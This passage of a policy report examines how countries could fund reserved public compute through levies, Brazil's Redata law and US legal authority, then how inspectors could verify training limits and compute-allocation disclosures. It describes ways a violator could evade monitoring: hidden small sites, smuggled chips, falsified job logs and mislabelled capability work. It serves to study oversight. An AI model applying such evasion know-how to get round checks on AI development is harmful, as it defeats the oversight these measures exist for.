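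Existing public compute programmes don't require anyone to take chips away from capability research, so developers have little reason to oppose them. But this also means a public data centre can train models for doctors and test safety methods while every private developer carries on as before.

#### Levies

A levy could pay for either option. The Canadian province of Alberta planned a 2% levy, starting on 31 December 2026, on computer hardware in data centres of 75 megawatts or more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alberta to Impose 2% Levy on Hardware at Data Centers* (2025). A 2% levy on 100,000 H100s would raise $60 million, enough to rent about 3,400 of them for a year. But Alberta would offset its levy against provincial corporate income tax, so a profitable data centre that paid that tax would owe nothing extra. A country that copied this design would fund its reserved share largely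 from tax it would have collected anyway.

The levy's effects depend on what it taxes. Bornstein and Bedi review a proposal to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and object that it would penalise those using clean power and encourage companies to move. They are more hopeful about a tax on the tokens that companies sell to users. But a token tax would suit a country with a training limit poorly, because it would make a school's chatbot more expensive and leave training and capability research untaxed. A levy on all chip-hours, with an exemption for registered beneficial projects, would fit the pledge better.

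Another model is a bottle deposit. A company would pay a deposit on each chip-hour and get it back for hours that went to a listed purpose. Michigan's bottle deposit had a 95% return rate after a year, although it is much easier to prove that someone returned a bottle than that a chip-hour contributed to public health.

#### Tradable obligations

Under a tradable obligation, every company would owe the same percentage but could pay another company to supply it. Suppose one company has 60,000 chips and another has 40,000, and each owes 10%. If the larger company has customers waiting and the smaller has spare capacity, the smaller could supply all 10,000 chips and sell the larger company credit for 6,000 of them. The country would get the same amount of compute at lower cost. However, a frontier developer could pay another company to supply its whole share and keep all its own chips on capability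 research, so a safety minimum for frontier developers should not be tradable.

The permit system that Bornstein and Bedi propose is meant instead to reduce the computation used in running AI models. They describe two common ways to hand out free permits in carbon markets. Grandfathering multiplies a company's past use by a factor below one, so the heaviest past users get the most permits. With a factor of 0.9, a company that used 60,000 chips' worth of compute would receive permits for 54,000. Benchmarking bases the allowance on the company's output and an efficiency standard, such as 90% of the industry average. Companies that beat the standard can sell their spare permits.

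Both methods reward efficiency, which lowers electricity bills and helps small companies but is a problem for a country trying to hold back the frontier. Bornstein and Bedi themselves argue that American export controls on chips pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find cheaper ways of training and running models. Scarce permits could push every developer in the country to do the same, and some of the techniques they found would also produce more capable models from runs below the training limit.

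Tradable permits should not apply to the training limit itself. Carbon permits can move between factories because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. But one training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP could produce a stronger model than either of two runs of 10^26 FLOP. If companies could combine their permits, the limit would no longer cap the size of a single run.

### Brazil's Redata

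Brazil has gone further than most countries in asking private data centres to reserve a share of their capacity. Its Redata scheme suspends federal taxes on data centre equipment for companies that agree to certain conditions. These include supplying at least 10% of the subsidised capacity to the Brazilian market and investing 2% of the equipment's value in research and development.

The government introduced Redata by provisional measure in September 2025, but the measure lapsed in February 2026 without a vote in Congress. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed a replacement bill as Law 15.504 on 15 September 2026. The government expects to forgo about 5.2 billion reais in tax in 2026 and 1 billion in each of the next two years, according to Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026).

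Companies were still waiting to use the law in late November. Some of its rules, including how companies qualify, depend on later regulation, according to Agência Brasil's *Sancionado regime especial para incentivar instalação de datacenters* (2026). Exame's *Lula deve assinar regras do Redata após voltar da COP31, diz Alckmin* (2026) reported that on 11 November the acting president, Geraldo Alckmin, predicted that Lula would sign the decree within two weeks of returning from the COP31 climate summit. The decree was also to settle how companies prove their research spending. On 24 November, Jornal de Brasília's *Discussão sobre gás natural atrasa benefícios fiscais para data centers* (2026) reported that a dispute between ministries over energy sources was delaying the rules. They were still under discussion the next day.

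The delay is expensive for companies. Several of the tax benefits end on 31 December 2026 because of a wider tax reform, according to *pl 278 26 seeks to reinstitute redata*, a briefing on the bill by the law firm Machado Meyer. The import tax relief continues within the scheme's five years. A company that accepts the conditions in 2027 will get less in return, so fewer may accept them.

#### What the 10% requires

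The base is narrow. TNOnline's *Senado aprova projeto para atrair 'boom' de datas centers no Brasil* describes it as 10% of the processing, storage and data handling that a company actually supplies from capacity installed with the tax benefits. Data centres that don't use the scheme owe nothing, and storage counts alongside AI. The company can't export its 10% or use it itself, even if it finds no Brazilian buyers. It has three ways to comply:

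- sell the capacity to customers in Brazil
- give it free of charge to research institutions or the government
- replace it with extra research investment worth 10% of the equipment bought with the tax benefit.

A company that buys 10,000 H100s for $300 million would owe $6 million in research investment and 1,000 chips' worth of service. Giving that service away would cost up to $17.5 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, and doing the extra research instead would cost $30 million. Almost any company would choose to sell the service to Brazilian customers at the market price, which would cost it nothing as long as there were enough of them.

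Serving the domestic market is therefore very different from serving a beneficial purpose. Computing sold to a Brazilian betting site or advertising agency counts towards the 10%, but chip-hours for a malaria project in Mozambique don't, because they would be an export. The free option comes closer to a reserved share, though companies have no reason under the law to prefer it.

The government instead designed Redata to bring some data processing back to Brazil and to stop the tax relief from becoming a gift to large foreign companies. Brazil processes about 60% of its digital load abroad, partly because doing it at home can cost up to 30% more, according to officials' figures in Veja's *Lula sanciona incentivo que pode levar a corrida bilionária por data centers*. Civil-society critics of the law told lawmakers that sovereignty takes more than servers on national soil and also requires things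 such as scientific capacity, control of data and energy independence, as Agência Brasil's *Senado aprova projeto que cria incentivos para data centers no Brasil* (2026) reported.

The penalties also suggest that the 10% is not the government's highest priority. A company that breaks its other commitments, such as those on energy or research, must pay the suspended taxes with interest and a fine. If it fails only to supply the domestic market, it loses the tax benefits on new purchases and has 180 days from the official notice to correct the problem before it is removed from the scheme, according to Folha do Juruá's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers*. A company that has already bought all its equipment would therefore lose little. If removed, it could apply again after two years, according to Mondaq's *Tributação para datacenters ganha regime especial com o Redata*.

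The law also lowers the two requirements, to 8% and 1.6%, for companies in the poorer North, Northeast and Centre-West regions. This is a sensible way to spread investment, but the regions with the greatest need for public computing would receive a smaller share of it.

#### Could Brazil have asked for more?

*Redata pode cortar em quase 20% o custo de operar GPUs* (Exame, 2026) reports a consultancy's estimate that the scheme could reduce the hourly cost of running AI chips in Brazil by almost 20%. A company whose costs fell by 20% could give away a tenth of its hours and still spend about 11% less than before for each hour it sold. By this rough calculation, the government could have required companies to provide the full 10% free of charge to hospitals, universities and laboratories.

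But Brazil is competing with other countries for these data centres. If its costs start 30% higher than those abroad, a 20% cut leaves them about 4% higher. Giving away a tenth of the hours would raise that to 16%, and some companies would build elsewhere. The two estimates come from different sources and may not cover the same costs, so the result is only a guide. Still, it shows why a country that uses tax relief to attract data centres can ask for little public benefit in return. A country with cheap power or scarce grid connections could ask for more.

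Redata doesn't limit training runs. It covers data centres that train AI models, and Exame quotes an executive who expects it to make Brazil more competitive at selling training services abroad. A company could meet every condition and use the other 90% of its capacity for a foreign developer's frontier training run. To turn Redata into the kind of pledge discussed here, Brazil would need to limit frontier runs and reserve capacity for listed purposes instead of for the domestic market.

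### Legal power over private compute

A government can buy computing time like any other customer, but ordering a company to provide it is harder. In the United States, for example, some of the AI Futures Project's proposals may need approval from Congress, and an agency with the power to compel audits might need a new law. The project believes the federal government could impose limits on frontier companies without other countries' consent.

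The group mentions the Defense Production Act as one possible way to control the supply of compute. This 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept orders that serve national defence and fill them ahead of other work. President Biden's rule on reporting large training runs relied on it. The Act defines national defence broadly, and President Trump used it in 2020 to obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Chip-hours for cyberdefence or epidemic modelling would be fairly easy to justify in the same way, but chip-hours for school tutors would not. The government also has to pay for what it orders, so the Act would give it priority but not free compute. Congress has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically, which makes it a weak basis for a permanent pledge.

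A president who acted without a law would probably lose in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it.

Congress could pass a law requiring companies to reserve a share of their compute, but the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. The closest precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a federal programme that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year. The programme was intended to support prices. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking and that the government had to pay for the raisins.

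A law that made a data centre give 15% of its hours to universities would look rather similar, although a court might decide that computing time differs from a physical crop. Requiring a developer to spend 25% of its compute on its own safety research would be easier to defend, because the company would keep control of its chips and choose the experiments. The rule would also resemble the safety testing that governments already require of drug and aircraft makers. The publication requirement could cause a separate dispute over trade secrets.

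For the United States, the most practical arrangement is therefore probably a mandatory safety minimum for frontier developers, combined with public money to buy chip-hours for everyone else. The government could also offer companies benefits, such as federal land for a data centre, in exchange for free chip-hours. As in Brazil, that would bind only the companies that accepted the offer.

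## How could other countries detect an oversized training run?

A government can send officials into the data centres on its territory. Other countries have less information, and they must allow for the possibility that the government is helping to hide a run. Most plans for verification, which means confirming that the government is keeping its pledge, follow the same steps. The country first declares its chips and data centres, and inspectors check whether the declaration is complete. Operators then report how they used the chips, and inspectors rerun samples of the reported work to confirm that it took place.

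The lower the training limit, the more precisely inspectors must account for the country's compute. At 40% utilisation, a run at the sample limit of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours, or 0.8% of what the Republic's million H100-equivalents can deliver in a year. To rule out a single run of that size, inspectors must account for more than 99% of the year's compute. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to account for about 99.99%.

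### Declaring the chips

In a chip registry, a country lists every AI chip with its owner and location. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart, two researchers at MIRI, point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start immediately, because the work requires access but no new technology. They would track chips rather than rely on searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites and only a few companies make the chips.

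New chips are easiest to register. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor. Chips that companies bought before the agreement are harder to register, since nobody had to do so at the time.

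Inspectors could also estimate a chip's location without visiting it. Servers around the world would send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. But each chip would have to identify itself with a secret digital key, and most existing chips are not secure enough to protect that key from a determined government.

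Cloud companies, which rent out chips, could provide another check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large run, and the cloud company confirms the notice before giving them access. This would help a government police its own developers, but it would be much less useful to other countries if the government and the cloud company colluded.

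### Is the list complete?

Other countries could first use sales records to trace who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have a known corporate owner. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s in one place, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three days.

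Smuggling can make the records very inaccurate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute.

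Inspectors can also look for the data centers themselves. Researchers have found many of them using permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements did not always match satellite images.

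A data centre is recognisable from above by its cooling equipment, but small sites don't need unusual cooling. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each size of site with how long a training run would take on that many H100s at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer sees | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an oddly small building | 10 months | 3 days |
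| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 10 months |

In the test behind the 10,000-chip figure, a computer program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Electricity records also become less useful below about that size. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough to check one by one, but millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a 0.1 MW site. A high training limit therefore loses much of its advantage for detection if a developer can combine many small sites.

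These figures apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think other countries could rule out that a government is hiding a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. Their estimate relies on open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

A large secret project also needs staff, some of whom may reveal it. Inspectors could interview engineers, and governments could protect and reward whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods as simple and close to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. Their success would depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

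### The 98.5% estimate

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about finding chips. In its *AI 2040* plan, the United States and China audit each other's data centres, and the project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that most chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. The two governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. They would then move the chips to licensed sites where the other country's auditors could watch them. Alexander helped to write the plan, so his account is sympathetic.

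The 98.5% figure is a forecast of how well a competent search would go. The project's more detailed modelling assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could obtain without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. Epoch AI's median estimate for past smuggling is higher, at about 3% of the 20.2 million chips. The comparison is a little unfair, because smugglers did not face joint control of the factories and investigators have since found out about some of the chips. But it suggests that reaching 98.5% would take a far better tracking system than today's.

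The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of today's chips. If they were H100s, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in ten days. Such a run is tolerable under the plan, which is meant to prevent a secret project from overtaking everyone else. The legal projects would have far more chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a runaway acceleration of AI research. The plan is to have made AI safe by then.

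A fixed training limit provides no such head start, because lawful developers stay at the limit and a hidden project could pass them in its first fortnight. Finding 98.5% of chips would therefore make a large secret programme much harder, but it wouldn't show that every country had kept the pledge. Better algorithms would also make the hidden chips more dangerous every year. Readers raised this objection when the AI Futures Project announced the plan, and the group replied that the plan also includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress.

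### Accounting for chip-hours

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips have been used for. In compute accounting, the operator logs every job, recording which chips it used, when it ran and what program it was. Inspectors confirm as many entries as they can and add up the chip-hours that remain unexplained. The country passes if that total is too small for a forbidden run.

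For the Republic, "too few" means fewer than 70 million chip-hours, assuming its chips run at 40% of their peak speed. A careful inspector would set a lower figure, because engineers who got more speed out of the chips would need fewer hours. At the full theoretical speed of an H100, the run would take only 28 million. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training make it a poor assumption that leftover hours at many small sites can't be combined, and they think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

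Power meters provide a check that doesn't depend on the operator's word. If the operator's log shows that a hall of chips was idle but the meter shows that it drew full power all week, the log is wrong. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell from electricity use alone whether busy chips were training a model or answering customers' questions, especially if a government were trying to mislead them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that giving inspectors access to the code for a period could help, because they would learn what each kind of job looks like on the meter. Baker and colleagues list a more basic problem that engineers still have to solve, which is predicting how much power a given job should use when run as efficiently as possible.

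Chips that are supposed to be idle are easier to check, because the operator can switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard switching chips off as the fallback for known sites in general, since a government can shut down a whole facility if nobody can establish what it is doing.

### Rerunning samples of the work

An accurate total doesn't help much if the entries are false. For example, the operator could log a month of weather forecasting that never happened. Inspectors can try to catch this by picking entries at random and repeating the work.

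The operator first commits to a record of each job by filing a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the program, the data and the results. Even a tiny change to the data produces a different hash. The operator keeps the data, and nobody can reconstruct it from the hash. If inspectors later choose that job, the operator loads the data into a machine that both sides trust. The machine checks that the data matches the hash, runs the program again and compares the results.

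The operator would save the model's parameters at regular intervals during a training run. Inspectors could start from one saved version, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether they arrive at the following version. The hashes would also show whether a run began with parameters from an earlier run, in which case both runs count towards the limit under the definition suggested earlier.

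Inspectors don't need to repeat much. If a fraction p of the records is false and they check k records at random,

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of uncovering misreporting in 0.1% of records. In the Republic, hiding a run at the sample limit would require falsifying about 0.8% of the year's records, if each record covered the same number of chip-hours. Inspectors would then need about 380 checks for a 95% chance of catching the run, or about 38,000 for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

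The arithmetic holds only if inspectors can recognise a false record, which is not yet certain. The same program can give slightly different results on the same chips, because the order of the calculations affects rounding, so a rerun may fail to match even an honest record. Inspectors also need to know that the program and data are real work and not something written to pass the test, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. A rerun also cannot detect chips that never appeared in the log.

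The trusted machine may be the hardest part politically. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. It could be small, since it would repeat only a sample of the computation, but it would handle some of the most valuable software in the world. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility a tall order.

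### Hardware that would make inspection easier

#### Slower links between chips

Inspectors could use the fact that chips training a model together must exchange very large updates, whereas chips answering written questions send out little more than the answers. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to everything else. Suppose each group could send 10 megabytes a second. One update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, would take more than a day to leave the group, and ordinary training needs a great many updates.

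The paper describes this as one of the most promising ideas, because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and inspectors never see any code. But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so a cap on link speed that works now may not work in five years. Slow links also block lawful training. Under the sample pledge, they would suit data centres that only serve customers, but a university training a medical model below the pledge's training limit would need fast links and more inspection.

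#### Recording the traffic

Another approach is to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit at the cluster's only connection to the outside world. It would hash the contents of each message and rewrite the parts that could carry a hidden signal, such as the message's exact timing. Inspectors would receive the hashes and could later demand the data behind them.

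Normally both sides would have to trust the device's chips, and neither would want to trust chips the other had supplied. The design avoids this by splitting the light in the optical fibre that carries the hashes, so the operator can see exactly what the inspectors receive. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar scheme in which both sides have to trust only simple components they can examine.

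The device is meant to stop the operator from getting a secretly trained model out of the cluster, not to prevent the training run itself. Inspectors must therefore also make sure that the cluster has no other connection and that nobody carries data out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to build a demonstration version of the device in a few months. For whole data centres, their paper *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unanswered questions about recording the much faster traffic between chips, including whether the split signal would need amplifying and whether manufacturers could make enough of the equipment.

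*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that combines traffic recording with random reruns in a sealed facility. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a later option. These prove mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing anything else about it, but they still take far more computing than the work they check.

#### Controls inside the chip

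Some leading AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing. It encrypts data to hide it from the machine's operator and lets the chip produce evidence of which program it is running. Two rivals could agree on a program, and each could give it secret data without revealing that data to the other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that current versions would withstand every government that tried to break them.

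New controls built into chips could do more, such as recording a chip's memory for later checks, but they would arrive slowly. Companies like Nvidia and Huawei would have to help design them, and the new chips would then have to replace the old ones. Rival governments would also worry about what else the chips might do. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

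A compromise is to attach a secure processor to an existing chip, in a case that destroys the processor if someone tampers with it. Engineers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips the chip communicates with.

#### How long would it take?

| Method | Estimated time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
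| Counting chips, installing cameras | Could start at once | Scher and Thiergart |
| Demonstration of a traffic recorder | A few months | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Devices attached outside the chip | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| One version of FlexHEG, designed and tested | Under two years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Monitoring technology for Plan A | One to two years | Alexander |
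| New controls built into chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
| Hardware methods that rival states could rely on | Two years to never | UN Scientific Advisory Board |

Expert opinion in the last row ranges from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The shorter estimates mostly cover the time needed to build a device and leave out the time another government's engineers would need to attack it and decide they trust it. A pledge that began next year would have to rely on visits, cameras, sales records and interviews.

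### How the main frameworks compare

Four studies have tried to put these methods together.

| Study | How it divides the problem | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Locating chips, ruling out large runs, confirming that tests used the right model | Enforcement; most training after pretraining |
| Baker and colleagues | Six layers, each meant to work independently | Projects using fewer than thousands of chips; whether the rule itself reduces danger |
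| Harack and colleagues | Five kinds of agreement, from sharing knowledge to regulating AI | Firm costs and dates for its traffic-recording scheme |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, finding hidden ones | Legal and commercial obstacles; what happens after a violation |

Baker and colleagues' six layers are security features in chips, traffic recorders, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. A violator would have to evade all six at once. Harack and colleagues put less weight on people, considering staff too unreliable for an agreement to depend on but useful as a second source of evidence. Their main conclusion is that countries cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

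All four studies focus on monitoring chips, with inspectors combining several methods. They also conclude that monitoring known data centres is manageable if governments are willing to open them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same small group of people did much of the work. Scher is also an author of the Oxford study by Harack and colleagues, Miles Brundage worked on that study and the six-layer study, and Koopmanschap and Barten build on all three earlier studies.

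The papers differ most on small sites. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, so inspectors must cover those too. Koopmanschap and Barten examine whether inspectors could find such places and conclude that verification would fail first at hidden sites. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the effort had gone into monitoring chips that inspectors already know about. That may be good enough for a limit of 10^26 FLOP for a few years, but the case for a low limit depends on finding hidden sites.

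### Chips that can't train

Governments could avoid much of this inspection if most chips were useless for training. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint in 2026, propose a "hardwired pause" in which factories switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making only chips for inference. Some of these would have an approved model built permanently into their circuits. As production grew, governments would retire the older chips, and people could go on using AI without anyone having to check what each data centre was doing.

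Inspectors would concentrate on the chip factories instead, because there are few of them and they are impossible to hide. Each of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

Building models into chips would do nothing about the millions of training chips already in use, so the first years would still require a thorough census. The professors also worry that the companies whose models went into the chips would become monopolies. The owner of a chip with a built-in model can't easily correct the model if it turns out to have a dangerous fault.

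The proposal suits a worldwide halt to frontier training better than the sample pledge, which would let much training continue. The professors would allow "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips openly under international supervision. A single country could do the same on a smaller scale by letting ordinary data centres import only inference chips and keeping training chips at a few inspected sites. Inspectors could then check most of the country's compute by doing little more than counting chips.

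### What would inspectors learn?

A company would be reluctant to let a rival country's officials near its data centre because they might see the model's parameters, which a competitor could copy, or training methods that took years to develop. Rerunning inference would also use customers' private conversations. A government might fear that an enemy could use a list of its chips and their locations to choose targets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and treat it as the main political obstacle to some agreements.

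The methods differ greatly in how much they expose:

- A chip count reveals how much compute a country has and where it is. Remote location checks can reduce the second part to a region.
- Power meters and slow links reveal how busy a site is, and nothing about the code.
- Hashes reveal almost nothing until inspectors ask for the data behind them.
- Reruns expose the actual code and data, at least to the machine that performs them.

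Inspectors could therefore use the less revealing methods everywhere and save reruns for a random sample. The trusted machine would report only an answer in an agreed form, such as "match" or "no match". Countries could also delay the checks so that any leaked secret would be months old. But the delay would give a violator those months to finish, and a run at the sample limit can take less than a month. Some cases will be ambiguous, and a person may then have to look at the code.

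Verification equipment that can check a chip's work may also be able to switch the chip off, so whoever controlled it could shut down another country's hospitals and banks. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown, and would limit monitoring to very large projects so that it doesn't reach ordinary users.

Military projects are the hardest to detect because even their existence may be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive sites, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. They also want research on data centres in containers, which inspectors would approve before the military moved them to undisclosed locations. If negotiators exempted a country's armed forces from the training limit to get it to sign, those forces could complete a run above the limit and other countries would have no right to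 ask about it.

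## How could the reserved share be checked?

To check a reserved share, an inspector must also judge what the work was for, and can learn very little about that from the chips. Suppose two companies each rent a thousand chips for a month, one to look for a tuberculosis drug and the other for a baldness cure. Both run the same software on similar molecular data. Their power meters show the same readings, and an inspector who reruns either job reproduces its results exactly. Those checks would be enough for a training limit, but they wouldn't show which company was working on tuberculosis.

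The training limit and the reserved share also give companies different reasons to mislead. A developer that breaks the limit tries to hide its work. A company with a share to fill will readily hand over documents but may overstate how much its projects benefit the public.

### An account of one company's compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published in November, gives the most detailed method for sorting compute by purpose. Companies would use it to prove that they had moved compute away from capability research, which is a narrower aim than reserving a share for public benefit. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year.

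The company starts by logging every job. Each entry includes the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. An entry for a research job also includes the code and data, with pointers to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. An entry for a customer's request includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is later used in training. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep it. In an invented example, one employee's training program takes 96,000 chip-hours and one customer's use takes 0.4.

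The company then converts its chips to a single unit, such as H100-equivalents. The right conversion depends on the work. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast, and memory speed often matters more for inference than for training. A company could therefore reasonably count an H200 as either 1 or 1.4 H100s. It would be tempted to use the higher figure for work that earned it credit. Dean and Larsen would require companies to publish their conversion ratios.

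Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Capability work includes experiments on algorithms, creating or filtering training data, training models, and internal inference that supports any of these. The company also estimates its idle compute, including spare chips kept for breakdowns and new racks not yet in use.

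Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the split. Dean and Larsen give one example of a company that is not holding back and another of the same company after it has moved compute to other uses:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with output that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
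| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability work, including the customer work that feeds training, falls from 66% of compute to 20%. The disclosure would also include the method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. A sample of 30 would almost certainly include a mislabelled project if 20% of the compute in that group were mislabelled, but would miss the mislabelling about a fifth of the time if only 5% were. Readers would also have to recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description.

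Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that the auditor must confirm both that the visible compute went where the company says and that the company has no hidden compute. The AI Futures Project would ideally give auditors the same access as a privileged employee, but thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties for lying were harsh.

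Dean and Larsen therefore want the disclosure to carry legal risk. A company could first include it in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, and later move it to its financial statements. They expect this would prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

### Where to draw the line

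The method depends heavily on the sorting step. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition of capability work. Restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the slowdown should hold even if companies reframe their projects to avoid the label, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. A definition that covered everything an AI company does would meet all three, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it leaves companies free to do safety research and lets outsiders keep using the models.

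They would rather classify harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They would also ignore activities that use very little compute. If this distinction proved too hard to apply, they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

A strict definition can discourage companies from reducing risks, which is one of the effects Casper and colleagues want compute accounting to avoid. If classifiers that detect misuse counted as capability work, a company close to its cap could save compute by running fewer of them. The sample pledge has a similar problem because its list includes safety *research*, and a classifier that screens customers' requests is arguably not research. A company could therefore get more credit by moving chips from a working monitor to an experiment that might fail.

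Anthropic has already published a rougher measurement, a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company attributed 6% of its research compute to safety and 12% to research that AI itself carried out, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that served safety and capabilities equally as capability work. It also cautions that companies have no standard method for such measurements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A company that split mixed projects evenly between the two categories could report a much higher safety share for the same research.

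### How much error would remain?

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to look for loopholes. Executives could lie, or staff could hide work from them. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies using outside compute and misclassifying capability work, both of which can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, a manager under pressure to meet a target may sincerely come to see a doubtful project as safety research. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. They also say that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

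A 6% error matters less for the reserved share than for the training limit. Suppose auditors could be wrong about how 6% of all the compute in the Republic, the imaginary country with a million H100-equivalents, was used. A reported share of 15% might then really be 9%, which would be disappointing but still a substantial contribution. But the same 6% would be about 526 million chip-hours, enough for seven training runs at the sample limit of 10^26 FLOP. Disclosures this accurate could be enough to check the reserved share, but inspectors would still need the stricter methods to check the training limit.

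The two kinds of checking help each other. Lifland warns that if governments only delay training runs, better methods will accumulate and cause a burst of progress when large runs resume. Governments could tell whether such methods were accumulating if they knew how much compute goes to research.

Other countries would also have to trust an auditor whose evidence they could not see. Anthropic recently let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff for a report on how fast the company was progressing. Anthropic then redacted much of the report because the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. Disclosing compute use could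 avoid some of this problem, since percentages reveal less than research methods do, but the sampled projects would be just as sensitive.

### From one company to a country

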